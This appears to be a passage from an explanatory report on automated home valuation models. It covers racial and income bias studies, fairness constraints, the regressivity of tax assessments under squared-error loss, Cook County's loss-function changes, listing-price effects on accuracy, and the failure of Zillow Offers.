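Veros, which sells an AVM, reported in 2022 that its model showed no racial bias. Its economists compared December 2021 sale prices in 50 Chicago ZIP codes with the model's estimates from immediately before each sale. They measured the share of homes undervalued by more than 15%, the share overvalued by more than 15%, and the median error. None of the three was significantly related to a ZIP code's racial makeup. A second study also found no link between undervaluation and the Black or Hispanic share of residents, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Veros Says It Study Shows AVM Eliminates Racial Bias* (2022).

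Neither the Veros study nor the Urban Institute's found systematic undervaluation, although the trade press contrasted their results. They disagree on the size of the errors, because larger errors would have raised both of Veros's 15% shares. Reena Agrawal, who co-wrote the Veros study, told National Mortgage News that the results probably differed because the two teams tested different models.

That is plausible, but the first Veros test was also weak. A ZIP code can contain both Black and white neighborhoods, and one month of sales in 50 ZIP codes could easily miss a real difference. Most homes also have an asking price shortly before they sell, and Pinto and Peter note that some AVMs "snap to a list price." If Veros's model uses asking prices, testing it at that point would make it look accurate everywhere.

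HouseCanary, another AVM company, reported in 2021 that its values become more favorable to homeowners as a tract's minority share rises, and presented this as evidence that its model has no racial bias. The result is evidence against undervaluation, but the model's errors still depend on who lives in the neighborhood, and the pattern may only reflect a tendency to overvalue cheap homes.

Company tests can also leave out the homes that are hardest to value. Brown and Engler explain that AVMs built for lenders often return no value when the data are poor, and HouseCanary itself has estimated that an AVM alone is suitable for only 40% of homes. If models return no value more often in Black neighborhoods, error rates for the remaining homes will understate the problem there.

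The newest study of a commercial AVM, by Runshan Fu, Yan Huang and three colleagues in *Marketing Science*, compares the effects of Zillow's Zestimate by neighborhood income rather than race. *New Research Finds Zillow's Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (INFORMS, 2025) reports that low-income neighborhoods gained the most from the Zestimate even though it was sometimes less accurate there. Brown and Engler describe a similar result from 4,000 homes in the Pittsburgh market. They explain that buyers and sellers in poorer neighborhoods had less idea of what a home was worth to begin with, so they learned more from even a rough estimate. A model can therefore be less accurate in one neighborhood than another and still be better than what people there had before.

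### Can developers train the difference away?

*Machine Learning Fairness in House Price Prediction* (Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad, 2025) tested two ways of removing racial and ethnic differences from a model. The study used data on 232,057 homes in San Antonio, Texas, and six common types of model: XGBoost and random forest, which combine many decision trees, and four neural networks. The inputs were five facts about each house and 52 neighborhood statistics that change over time, such as income and unemployment, but did not include race or ethnicity.

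The models predicted the yearly percentage change in the county appraisal district's value for each home, not its sale price. The researchers chose this target because price levels can differ by race, while the yearly changes in their data mostly did not. This keeps the existing gap out of both the training data and the test. If the district values a home 20% too low every year, a model can predict each change perfectly and the home's valuation will still be 20% too low.

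The experiment used two definitions of fairness. Independence means that predicted changes have the same distribution in every type of neighborhood. Separation means that they have the same distribution in every type of neighborhood among homes with the same actual change. On one measure of independence, where 0 is ideal, the actual changes scored 0.03 when the researchers compared majority non-Hispanic white tracts with all others. The random forest's predictions scored 0.40, so the model had created a difference that barely existed in the data. It could do this even though race was not an input, because the neighborhood statistics are correlated with race. XGBoost, which scored 0.28, relied most on the unemployment rate.

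The first correction, Correlation Remover, removes the inputs' linear correlation with neighborhood type before training. The second adds a constraint during training that pushes the model toward similar predictions for both groups. The table gives the results for the same comparison of tracts, and lower is better in every column. Using the previous year's change as the forecast gives a prediction error of 0.165.

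| Model | Prediction error, original | Prediction error, with constraint | Dependence on group, original | Dependence, correlations removed | Dependence, with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.075 | 0.074 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Random forest | 0.077 | 0.072 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| MLP | 0.079 | 0.072 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| TabNet | 0.082 | 0.068 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| LSTM | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
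| GRU | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Across all the models and comparisons, the constraint improved the median independence score by about 23% and the median separation score by about 6%. Removing correlations did not clearly improve results overall and barely changed accuracy. With the constraint, average prediction error fell slightly, from 0.077 to 0.074, so improving fairness did not require giving up accuracy here.

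But some bad failures do not show up in the medians. Under the constraint, TabNet became both the most accurate model in the table and the one that depended most on the type of neighborhood. On four of the six fairness measures, the average across models did not improve. A developer who applied either correction could not assume that it had worked.

The experiment also has little to do with Black neighborhoods in particular, since only 5,893 of the homes were in majority-Black tracts and more than 161,000 were in majority-Hispanic ones. Independence is also a doubtful goal for a valuation model. If home values really rise faster in one group of neighborhoods, a model can satisfy independence only by getting some values wrong.

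### Why would the errors be larger?

An AVM needs recent sales of similar homes. Brown and Engler point out that there are fewer majority-minority neighborhoods than majority-white ones, so the model has fewer sales from majority-minority neighborhoods to learn from. Grodzicki and Cannon's study of human appraisers offers indirect support, since the racial gap in low appraisals faded where other appraisers had recently valued many homes. A shortage of sales probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because the gap in the Urban Institute's 2020 study remained after controlling for turnover.

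Missing data on homes' condition would fit the pattern of errors well. Suppose two houses on a street have the same size and age, but one has a new kitchen and the other has a leaking roof. A model without data on condition will give them the same value, which is too low for the first and too high for the second. The errors are large but not consistently too high or too low, which is what the 2020 study found. They are also larger in percentage terms where homes are cheap, since $30,000 of repairs is 30% of a $100,000 home and 7.5% of a $400,000 one. Brown and Engler cite evidence that condition varies more in communities of color.

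The 2022 follow-up controlled for exterior condition and still found a gap. Pinto and Peter reply that a house's interior can be in very different condition from its exterior. They looked up 20 Chicago properties with high assessments relative to their sale prices and report abnormalities in 80% of the detached houses. Some of the abnormalities were visible only in listing photos. Because the 20 properties were chosen for valuations that looked wrong, they can't show how much of the racial gap comes from interiors. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could measure this because their appraisal records describe interiors, and Pinto and Peter want regulators to require them to do so.

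Pinto and Peter's other explanation, about buyers, looks too small to account for the 3.5-point gap. They estimate that first-time buyers overbid by about 1% and that seller concessions can reach 3% of the price. If first-time buyers and concessions were each 20 percentage points more common in Black neighborhoods, together they would add at most 0.8 points to the average error there.

Foreclosures and other distressed sales may also make automated valuations less accurate in Black neighborhoods. Almajed and colleagues cite research by Amir Kermani and Francis Wong that found greater losses of value from such sales in Black and Hispanic communities. A model trained on distressed sales may undervalue ordinary homes nearby, while one trained without them may overvalue the next distressed home. This is a reasonable guess about AVMs, but Kermani and Wong studied prices and did not measure model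 errors.

### Should a model repeat a discriminatory price?

More sales and better data on homes' condition would bring estimates closer to sale prices, but would not correct for discrimination that lowers those prices. In neighborhood D in the first table, for example, homes sell for $200,000 but would sell for $250,000 without discrimination.

Brown and Engler argue that even a perfect AVM would reproduce the discrimination in current sale prices, and they want companies to develop models that don't depend on those prices. Howell and Korver-Glenn's *Appraised* (2022) makes a similar case about human appraisals. Planetizen's *Racial Gap in Home Appraisals Increasing* (2022) reports that they call for an approach that does not rely on past sales. On the other side, Peter told the House Financial Services Committee that "mis-valuing" millions of properties could hurt minority owners, and compared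 it to a federal homeownership drive of the 1990s that he blames for millions of foreclosures.

If a home would sell for $250,000 without discrimination but the model estimates its market price of $200,000, the seller gets $50,000 less. The model didn't create that loss, but its estimate makes the lower price look right. An owner who wants to borrow 80% of the home's value can get $160,000 rather than $200,000, while the lender loses only the interest on the extra $40,000. The lower limit matters most for home equity lines of credit, for which lenders often use an AVM with no appraiser.

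If the model estimates $250,000 instead, the same owner can borrow $200,000. That is the home's full sale price, so the lender would lose money on a foreclosure after paying the legal costs. The owner has more cash but would have to find money for the selling costs to sell the home and repay the loan. A seller gains little, because a lender bases a purchase loan on the lower of the price and the valuation. The seller might also lose months by asking too much.

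Higher estimates could eventually raise sale prices. Brown and Engler cite an unpublished study of three cities in which a 1% rise in the Zestimate raised sale prices by 0.15%. At that rate, raising the estimate from $200,000 to $250,000, a much larger change than an ordinary update, would add about $7,500 to the price. They call this research inconclusive.

For property tax, the market price is the better target even for someone who thinks it is discriminatory. If discrimination has lowered a home's price from $250,000 to $200,000, a 1% tax based on the higher figure would cost the owner $2,500 a year instead of $2,000, in addition to the $50,000 loss in value. Smith and colleagues argue that bringing assessments closer to sale prices makes taxes fairer even when those prices are biased, though it can't fully solve the problem while homes in Black neighborhoods remain devalued. They also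 suggest that local governments consider "blinded sales" where buyers pay minority sellers less.

A model of fair value also requires an estimate of the discount, and researchers disagree about its size. For a home that sells for $200,000, the Brookings estimate of 23% implies a fair value of about $260,000, while the 0.3% that Pinto and Peter found after controlling for credit scores implies $200,600. Mark Willis of New York University told American Banker that the two sets of findings show real differences between neighborhoods that discrimination alone can't explain.

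Brown and Engler propose two ways around this, which they admit are far from perfect. A model could value a home without using its location, or estimate what the same home would sell for in a different neighborhood. Either method would remove the effects of schools, commutes and flood risk along with the effect of race, so the result would not measure discrimination. Showing owners this figure alongside the market estimate would be safer than lending against it.

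## Why does minimizing average error overvalue cheap homes?

Market price is the right target for property tax, but even a model that predicts it as accurately as its data allow will tend to value cheap homes too high and expensive homes too low. Owners of cheap homes then pay a larger percentage of their home's value in tax than owners of expensive homes do, a pattern assessors call regressivity. The loss function and gaps in the data are enough to produce this pattern, without any coding bug or prejudice.

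A model without data on condition gives a renovated house and an otherwise identical run-down one the same value. If they sell for $300,000 and $200,000, a model that minimizes squared error in log prices will value both at about $245,000, which is 22% too high for the cheaper house and 18% too low for the other. Cheap homes are more likely than others to sell for less than a model would predict from their records, so the model overvalues them on average.

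Developers often train on log prices so that equal percentage errors count equally, but this doesn't prevent regressivity.

### The slope equals R² minus 1

Let Y be the log of a home's sale price and X the data the model has about it. The prediction that minimizes squared log error is f(X) = E[Y | X], the average log price of homes with those data. The error, e = f(X) − Y, is the log of the valuation ratio, which is the model's value divided by the sale price. If we plot e against Y for many sales, the slope of the best-fitting line is

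slope = Cov(e, Y) / Var(Y) = [Cov(f, Y) − Var(Y)] / Var(Y).

The part of the price that the model cannot predict is uncorrelated with its prediction, so Cov(f, Y) = Var(f). R² is the share of the variation in log prices that the model explains, or Var(f) / Var(Y). Therefore

slope = R² − 1.

Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Property Tax*, prove an equivalent result. The slope is negative for any model that leaves some price variation unexplained. Real models only approximate the ideal predictor, so their slopes can differ from the one this formula gives.

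If R² is 0.85, the slope is −0.15. In a county with a typical price of $300,000 (the price at the average log), a home that sells for P has a valuation ratio of about (P / 300,000)^−0.15. At half the typical price the ratio is 2^0.15, or 1.11, and at twice the typical price it is 0.90. Smith and colleagues show that, with no exemptions, the effective tax rate is the legal rate multiplied by this ratio. The table uses a legal rate of 1%.

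| Sale price | Model's value | Valuation ratio | Tax | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $166,400 | 1.11 | $1,664 | 1.11% |
| $300,000 | $300,000 | 1.00 | $3,000 | 1.00% |
| $600,000 | $540,800 | 0.90 | $5,408 | 0.90% |

The owner of the $150,000 home pays a rate 23% higher than the owner of the $600,000 home, although the model explains 85% of the variation in log prices and its average log error is zero.

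### How assessors measure regressivity

Assessors check their valuations against sale prices in ratio studies. The International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO), a professional body, sets the accepted ranges in its *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2013). Compliance with its standards is voluntary unless a state requires it.

The coefficient of dispersion (COD) measures how much valuation ratios vary. It is their average distance from the median, as a percentage of the median. The price-related differential (PRD) is the plain average of the ratios divided by an average that weights each home by its price. If expensive homes have lower ratios, the weighted average is lower than the plain one and the PRD is above 1. Price-related bias (PRB) is a regression slope that estimates how much the ratio changes, relative to the median ratio, each time a home's value doubles. A PRB of −0.05 means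 that the ratio falls by 5% of the median ratio per doubling.

The IAAO's draft revised *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2026) would make a new measure, the Vertical Equity Indicator (VEI), the main test. To calculate it, sort homes into groups by value, subtract the lowest group's median ratio from the highest group's, and divide the difference by the overall median. The table shows all four measures for the three homes above, with the cheapest and most expensive homes as the VEI's lowest and highest groups.

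| Measure | Accepted range | Result for the three homes |
|---|---|---|
| COD | 5 to 15 for older or varied single-family areas | 6.9 |
| PRD | 0.98 to 1.03 | 1.05 |
| PRB | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.11 |
| VEI (draft) | −10% to 10% | −21% |

The three valuations easily pass the COD test but fail every test for regressivity. Real assessments show a similar pattern. In 2025, 9.8% of the property categories that the Idaho State Tax Commission (2026) tested failed the COD standard, while 43.2% failed the PRD standard.

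A very low COD is also a warning sign. It can mean that the model overfits, or that the assessor has been "sales chasing", which is revaluing recently sold homes to match their sale prices without revaluing neighboring homes. The ratio study then looks excellent but gives little information about unsold homes.

A few high-priced homes can distort the PRD and make assessments look regressive when they aren't, according to the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Equity in Property Tax Assessments* (2024). The PRD can also miss a strong pattern. The draft standard includes a demonstration sample of 54 sales with a PRD of 0.993, well within the accepted range, but the sample's PRB of 0.19 and VEI of 49% both indicate that expensive homes have much higher ratios than cheap ones.

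The first draft, in 2025, focused on the VEI. Members objected, so the May 2026 draft also describes the older measures, but it still uses the VEI to test compliance (IAAO, 2026). A jurisdiction would fail only if its VEI were outside the range by a statistically significant amount. The IAAO's board must approve the draft before it replaces the 2013 standard.

### Could the slope be an illusion?

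All these measures use the sale price as a stand-in for a home's value, but sale prices partly reflect luck. A seller in a hurry might accept $280,000 for a house worth $300,000. If the assessor correctly values it at $300,000, the ratio of valuation to sale price is 1.07, and the house looks cheap and overvalued. A house that sells for more than it is worth looks expensive and undervalued. Luck in sale prices will therefore produce a negative slope even if every valuation is perfect.

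The false slope is minus the share of the variance in log prices that comes from luck. Luck would have to account for 15% of the variance to produce a slope of −0.15 by itself. If log prices have a standard deviation of 0.6, about a third of homes would then have to sell for at least 26% more or at least 21% less than they were worth. That seems too much for ordinary sales, so luck probably explains only part of a slope this steep.

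PRB tries to reduce the problem by changing how it ranks homes. Ranking them by sale price exaggerates regressivity, and ranking them by the assessor's valuation has the opposite effect. PRB uses the average of the two, after dividing the valuation by the median ratio:

value = ½ × (sale price + valuation / median ratio).

In the example with perfect valuations, only half of the luck enters this average, so the false slope shrinks by about half. But a slope caused by missing data also shrinks by about half.

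A home may sell for less than its valuation because the seller had bad luck, in which case the valuation was right, or because the roof leaks and the assessor has no record of it, in which case the valuation was wrong. Valuations and prices alone can't distinguish the two cases, because in both the price equals the valuation plus something unrelated to the valuation. More data about the homes can help, because a model with data on the roof will predict the lower price, while no fact about the house will predict luck.

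The level of regressivity is more uncertain than changes in it. Smith and colleagues cite simulations by Daniel McMillen and Ruchi Singh in which regression-based measures were biased toward finding regressivity but still responded to changes in it. Comparing two models on the same sales is therefore safer than judging one model by its slope.

### More data usually improves both accuracy and fairness

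Smith and colleagues studied 26 million sales of single-family homes from 2018 to 2023 in 95% of US counties. They found a negative slope in the existing assessments of 98% of those counties. Because luck pushes this measure toward regressivity, some of the counties with a negative slope may assess homes fairly. Counties with smaller percentage errors tended to have less regressive assessments.

To test whether missing data cause regressivity, researchers built two simple linear models of sale prices for each of 2,059 counties. Both used the timing of the sale. One also used three facts about each property, such as its size, construction quality and year built, and the other added every further fact available, between one and twelve depending on the county. The extra data changed both accuracy and fairness by a statistically significant amount in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of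 them. This means that luck can't explain the whole slope, but it doesn't mean that more data helps everywhere, because the other 1,151 counties did not have significant changes in both.

These simple models may be worse than what assessors already use, so Smith and colleagues ran a second test that started from counties' existing assessments. One model predicted prices from the assessed value and the timing of the sale. Another also used public Census data on the surrounding few blocks, including income, education and unemployment, but not race. The test covered 1,619 counties, excluding those in the 17 states that cap annual increases in assessments. Adding the Census data significantly changed both accuracy and fairness in 238 counties. The two improved together in 229 of these and moved in opposite directions in nine.

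This improvement is cheap, but it works in only about one in seven counties. Better models also can't fix regressivity caused by the law. A cap on annual increases shifts tax onto homes whose values have grown slowly, and ten states have no rule on how often assessors must revalue homes.

Appeals can make assessments more accurate on average but less fair. Suppose an assessor overvalues a $200,000 home and an $800,000 home by 10% each. The average error is 10%, but both owners pay the same effective tax rate. If only the owner of the $800,000 home appeals and gets the error corrected, the average error falls to 5%, but the owner of the $200,000 home now pays an effective rate 10% higher than the other owner's. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth between 2021 and 2023.

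### Changing the loss function in Cook County

Smith and colleagues recount that assessors in Cook County took bribes to lower the assessments of high-value properties. The assessor's office later overhauled its methods and now publishes the code and documentation for its residential model, so outsiders can check which loss function the model minimizes, which is rarely possible with a commercial AVM.

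The model uses LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees. Acevedo Villena and colleagues, two of whom work for the assessor's office, rebuilt the model to test changes to its loss function. They used 382,897 sales from 2016 to 2024, with 95 facts about each home and its surroundings. They held back the newest 10% of these sales for testing. They also retrained the models on all of these sales and tested them on 26,641 sales from 2025.

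The ordinary model had a slope of −0.150 on the held-out sales, the same as in the example above. The cheapest tenth of homes had a median ratio of 1.15, while the medians for the other nine tenths were all between 0.91 and 0.96. The ratios therefore dropped mostly after the cheapest tenth, instead of declining steadily as prices rose.

The researchers tried two changes. For each sale i, let eᵢ be the log error, yᵢ the log price, and ȳ the average log price in the training data. The covariance between errors and prices is

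C = (1/n) Σ eᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ).

The covariance penalty adds its square to the usual loss:

minimize (1/n) Σ eᵢ² + (ρ/2) C².

The number ρ sets the strength of the penalty. When C is negative, the penalty pushes predictions down for cheap homes and up for expensive ones.

The weighted surrogate gives more weight to errors on homes far from the typical price:

minimize (1/n) Σ [1 + ρ (yᵢ − ȳ)²] eᵢ².

With ρ at 0.954, a home that sells for half or twice the typical price has a weight of 1.46, and one that sells for a quarter or four times that price has a weight of 2.83. Pulling estimates for unusual homes toward the average now increases the loss more. Errors that cancel out in the covariance penalty still count here, because each one is squared separately.

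They compared both methods with a much simpler correction that requires no retraining. It takes the finished log predictions and stretches them away from the average:

new prediction = ȳ + b × (old prediction − ȳ).

If the typical price is $300,000 and b is 1.027, a valuation of $150,000 becomes about $147,000 and one of $600,000 becomes about $611,000.

| Method | PRB, held-out sales | PRB, 2025 sales | R² in dollars, held-out | Average error, held-out |
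|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.088 | −0.103 | 0.893 | $75,976 |
| Covariance penalty | −0.066 | −0.079 | 0.901 | $74,167 |
| Simple rescaling | −0.066 | −0.081 | 0.900 | $74,151 |
| Weighted surrogate | −0.045 | −0.062 | 0.897 | $75,468 |
| Surrogate and rescaling | −0.024 | −0.041 | 0.901 | $74,411 |

The weighted surrogate cut the PRB by 49% on the held-out sales, from −0.088 to −0.045, which is just inside the accepted range. On the 2025 sales, it cut the PRB by 39%, which left it outside the range. R² in dollars rose from 0.893 to 0.897, but the typical error in log prices also rose, by 3.1%. The rise in R² came partly from a change in the overall level of valuations, and it shrank or reversed when the researchers adjusted for that change.

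Simple rescaling did about as well as the covariance penalty, so an assessor who wants a modest correction could get most of the benefit with one line of code. But using rescaling alone to remove the slope entirely sacrifices much more accuracy. Setting b to 1.160, enough to bring the slope to zero in the validation data, reduced R² to 0.806 and raised the average error to $87,182.

None of the methods corrected the overvaluation of the cheapest homes. When the held-out sales were sorted into 30 groups by price, the cheapest group still had a median ratio of 1.53 under the surrogate. Sorting by sale price exaggerates this figure, since the group will include homes that sold for less than they were worth. Stronger penalties brought the summary measures closer to neutral, but the surrogate then undervalued some lower- and middle-priced homes while the cheapest stayed overvalued, which an auditor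 who looked only at the PRB would miss.

Both methods reduced the PRB in each of eight other counties, where the data came from a commercial provider. The median reduction was 62% for the covariance penalty, 64% for the surrogate and 53% for rescaling.

The office added the covariance penalty to its public code as an option in July 2026. The published results come from the researchers' own version of the model and don't cover the assessments the office issued or the resulting tax bills. Those assessments and bills could show a different effect because the office reviews the model's values before issuing them and owners can appeal afterward.

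A penalty that reduces the slope can also overcorrect, because it acts the same way whether the slope comes from missing data or from luck. If part of the slope comes from luck, forcing the slope to zero would value cheap homes below what they are really worth. Acevedo Villena and colleagues acknowledge that a flatter slope does not by itself prove that assessments are fairer, and they do not recommend a particular penalty strength.

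### Do accuracy and fairness conflict?

Smith and colleagues found almost no conflict between accuracy and fairness, while Acevedo Villena and colleagues found that log errors rose as regressivity fell. The results are compatible because the two teams changed different things. Smith and colleagues gave the models more data, which can raise R² and so flatten the slope. Acevedo Villena and colleagues kept the data the same and changed what the model minimized. The ordinary model is already fitted to minimize squared log error, so changing the objective should increase that error.

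An assessor can make a modest correction with little added error, but the error grows quickly with larger corrections. In the example with an R² of 0.85, rescaling with b at 1.027 changes the slope from −0.150 to −0.127 and raises the typical log error by only 0.2%. Removing the slope entirely requires a b of about 1.18 and raises the error by 8.5%.

Whether there is a conflict also depends on how we measure accuracy. The Cook County model minimizes log error, not dollar error, so a change that increases log error can still reduce dollar error. This is why R² in dollars could rise in the table.

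Smith and colleagues give a formula that explains when the two goals separate. For log valuations v and log prices y, the slope depends on their covariance:

Cov(v, y) = ½ [Var(v) + (average error)² − (mean squared error) + Var(y)].

Reducing the mean squared error raises the covariance and flattens the slope, unless the valuations also become less spread out. A model that pulls its valuations toward the average can therefore become both more accurate and more regressive.

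Acevedo Villena and colleagues found such a case when they compared LightGBM with ordinary linear regression on the same sales. LightGBM was more accurate, with an R² in dollars of 0.894 against 0.799, but also more regressive, with a PRB of −0.091 against −0.016. The two models processed the data differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm. It is still a reason for caution about Smith and colleagues' advice that assessors adopt tree-based models such as LightGBM. Their evidence that accuracy and fairness improve together comes mostly from adding data, so a county that only switches algorithms should check PRB separately.

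An earlier attempt to improve the Cook County model seemed to avoid the conflict without new sources of data. Candogan, Han and Lu (2023), in *Achieving Fairness and Accuracy in Regressive Property Taxation*, sorted homes into groups by the previous year's assessment, trained a separate model for each group and blended the results at the boundaries. Regressivity fell, and R² on the test sales rose from 0.829 to as much as 0.865. However, they tuned the groups and the blending to maximize R² on those same test sales, so the gain in accuracy is probably overstated.

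### Who pays the extra tax?

Black and Hispanic owners are more likely to own lower-priced homes, so they bear more of the cost of regressive assessments. Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard estimated the racial effect of this regressivity in *The Assessment Gap* (2022). According to Smith and colleagues' summary of the study, Black residents pay about 10% more in property tax, and Hispanic residents about 13% more, for the same public services. These estimates control for taxing jurisdiction, income and property characteristics.

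The general slope is probably too small to produce gaps of this size by itself. Suppose homes in Black neighborhoods sell for 23% less than similar homes elsewhere, the disputed Brookings estimate. With a slope of −0.15, their valuation ratios would be only about 4% higher. But if an assessor's model had no data on neighborhoods, it would miss the entire discount, and the ratios for these homes would be 30% higher. We might expect an estimate of 10% to 13% if assessors capture only part of the price difference between neighborhoods.

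Smith and colleagues' test with Census data fits this explanation. On average, adding the data lowered assessed values in areas where more than about 30% of residents were Black and raised them elsewhere. These are averages for small areas, so they do not show how much individual Black owners would save.

The covariance penalty and the weighted surrogate take account of price but not race. If two homes both sell for $200,000 but the model values the one in a Black neighborhood at $230,000 and the other at $170,000, the errors cancel in the covariance penalty. The surrogate penalizes both errors, but the model can't correct them without data that distinguish the two neighborhoods. An auditor would have to compare valuation ratios between neighborhoods for homes with similar prices to find this problem.

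## What happens when a valuation model is tested on one task and used for another?

Assessors and researchers usually test a valuation model against sale prices, which exist only for homes that sold. Lenders, assessors and cash buyers mostly need values for homes that aren't for sale. A model can be very accurate for homes on the market and much less accurate for others, so an error rate is of little use unless you know which homes it covers.

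### Asking prices make a model look accurate

Sellers usually ask for something close to what they eventually get, so a model that uses the asking price starts with most of the answer. Let M be the value a model would estimate without the asking price, L the asking price and w the weight the model gives it:

estimate = w × L + (1 − w) × M.

Suppose a house sells for $300,000 after its owner asked for $306,000. Without the asking price, the model would have valued it at $270,000, which is 10% too low. If w, the weight on the asking price, is 0.9, the estimate is $302,400 and the error is only 0.8%. An identical house next door that isn't for sale still gets the $270,000 valuation.

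The Zestimate has used asking prices directly since June 2019, along with listing descriptions and days on the market, according to Zillow's *Introducing a new and improved Zestimate algorithm*. This is sensible for predicting a listed home's sale price, but we can learn little from it about unlisted homes.

For *Human-Algorithm Interactions* (2022), Fu, Jin and Liu recorded the Zestimates of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. In Pittsburgh, the average Zestimate was 11% below the average asking price just before homes went on the market and about 1% below just after. News about the housing market could have moved both Zestimates and asking prices, so the researchers also compared homes recorded one day before listing with homes recorded one day after. The Zestimate tracked the asking price slightly more closely on the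 day after.

The real estate agent Firks reports in *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?* that Zillow's median error in August 2026 was 1.78% for homes on the market and 7.20% for off-market homes. Half of the estimates in each group were within that margin of the sale price. Zillow's accuracy page, updated in July 2025, has more detail.

| Measure | Homes on the market | Homes off the market |
|---|---|---|
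| Median error | 1.83% | 7.01% |
| Within 5% of the sale price | 84.0% | 38.7% |
| Within 10% | 95.4% | 62.7% |
| Within 20% | 98.8% | 83.2% |
| Homes with a Zestimate | 1.9 million | 116.3 million |

Part of the difference between the columns probably comes from the photos and corrected facts in a listing, which a lender valuing an unlisted home may not have either. The on-market error rate is also a poor guide to where the model works well for off-market homes. Boston and Cleveland have the same on-market error, 2.45%, but their off-market errors are 6.74% and 9.00%.

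### Recording the estimate before the listing

A fairer test records the model's estimate before the owner sets an asking price. The tester stores the model's values for every home in an area, waits for some to sell, and compares each sale price with the last value stored before the listing. HouseCanary's *Why Prelist Benchmarks Matter More for AVM Accuracy* recommends this approach because 98% to 99% of homes are off the market at any time. The argument is sound, though HouseCanary may expect its own AVM to do well on such a test.

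Testers have to save a model's estimates when they are published. Zillow shows a history of each home's Zestimate, but Fu and colleagues explain that Zillow produces this history by running its newest model on old data. The history can therefore look more accurate than the estimates people saw at the time.

Even this test somewhat overstates the accuracy of a public estimate, because the estimate can affect the price. Fu and colleagues estimate that a 1% higher Zestimate leads the seller to ask for 0.66% more. This is less of a problem for a lender's private AVM.

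The test also leaves out homes that never sell. Clear Capital, another AVM vendor, acknowledges in *A Lender’s Guide to the Top 3 AVM Testing Methods* that most tests do not show how AVMs perform when there is no known benchmark, as in home equity lending. The company recommends testing models against refinance appraisals. These cover homes more like the ones a home equity lender has to value, but there are no sale prices to check the appraisals against, as Krivorotov and Lacour-Little (2020) note in *AVM versus Appraisal-Based Underwriting in Refinance Mortgages*. Sale prices are still the stronger benchmark, so a lender would do best to run both tests.

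### How reliable are confidence scores?

Many AVMs return a measure of uncertainty with each value. One common measure is the forecast standard deviation (FSD), the model's estimate of the spread of its percentage errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, an FSD of 10% means that about 68% of homes should sell within 10% of the estimate. Confidence scores also measure uncertainty, but each company chooses its own scale, so an 85 from one company may not mean the same as an 85 from another.

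Zillow publishes a range alongside its home value estimate, the Zestimate. Zillow's *Building the Neural Zestimate* explains that the company trains its model to predict high and low values as well as the most likely one, and hides the Zestimate when the range is too wide. In one example, the Zestimate is $260,503 and the range runs from $226,638 to $307,394, or from 13% below the estimate to 18% above it.

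An auditor can check such measures by counting. Among 1,000 sales with an FSD of 10%, about 680 should be within 10% of the estimate. If only 550 are, the true standard deviation is about 13% and the model is overconfident. But Clear Capital's *How to Conduct a Bulletproof AVM Test* lists this check as optional, and Zillow's accuracy page does not give the share of sale prices that fall inside the range. There is little public evidence that confidence scores are reliable.

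An asking price can raise a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Fu and colleagues found that the Zestimate's confidence interval narrowed after listing, so checking confidence scores on listed homes would not justify trusting them on unlisted ones. A confidence score can also be right on average but too high in particular neighborhoods, such as those where homes' condition varies a lot and the model has no data on it.

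### What happened to Zillow Offers?

Zillow Offers bought homes directly from their owners, made light repairs and resold them. In February 2021, Zillow announced that the Zestimate would become its initial cash offer, before taxes and fees, for eligible homes in more than 20 cities (Zillow, 2021). The announcement gave the Zestimate's median error as 1.9%, but that was the rate for homes on the market, and the service was for owners who wanted to avoid listing. The median error for off-market homes was probably close to 8%, since Inman (2021) reported that a June update reduced it by one percentage point to 6.9%. Zillow expected that update to increase the number of Zestimate offers by 30%.

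Zillow did not set the final price from the Zestimate alone. Claims Journal's *Zillow’s Price Estimates Are Now Cash Offers in Homebuying Push* (2021) describes how, when an owner accepted the offer, Zillow sent an inspector to check its information about the home. According to Zillow's annual report for 2021 (*Form 10-K*), the company priced homes using in-person evaluations as well as algorithms, and allowed for repairs, time to resale and selling costs.

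In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On October 18 it stopped signing new purchase contracts for the rest of the year, citing limited capacity to renovate homes. On November 2 Zillow (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business, Zillow Offers, and cut its workforce by about 25%. It also wrote down its inventory by about $304 million because it had paid more for homes that quarter than it now expected to sell them for. The write-down for the full year was $407.9 million, and the division that included Zillow Offers lost $881 million before taxes.

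The third-quarter write-down comes to about $31,400 per home bought, or 8% of the year's average resale price of $387,600. It measures overpayment only roughly, because it also reflects selling costs and does not subtract expected profits on other homes.

Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated." According to Fortune (2021), he told investors that the business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. The Zestimate, however, estimates a home's current value. In its annual report, Zillow also blamed renovation capacity, labor shortages and supply chains. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes the company as also saying that a large enough business would have needed too much capital for too low a return.

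Commentators outside the company offered other explanations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) wrote that Zillow had struggled to read the pandemic housing market, and in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* the economist Ali Wolf said that "COVID broke our models." Both explanations are plausible. The filings show that Zillow paid too much, but they do not divide the loss between the Zestimate, inspections, price forecasts and repair costs, so they do not establish that a faulty Zestimate was the reason.

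The Zestimate may have been right on average. Zillow reports that after the June 2021 update, its off-market estimates were about equally likely to be above or below the sale price. A company can still lose money buying homes at unbiased estimates, because owners choose which offers to accept.

### Unbiased offers can still lose money

Suppose a company's offers are right on average, with bell-curve errors that have a standard deviation of 7% of the home's value. Suppose also that owners know exactly what their homes are worth and accept only offers above that. Half of them will accept. If e is the error and σ its standard deviation, the average overpayment on accepted offers is

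E[e | e > 0] = σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ.

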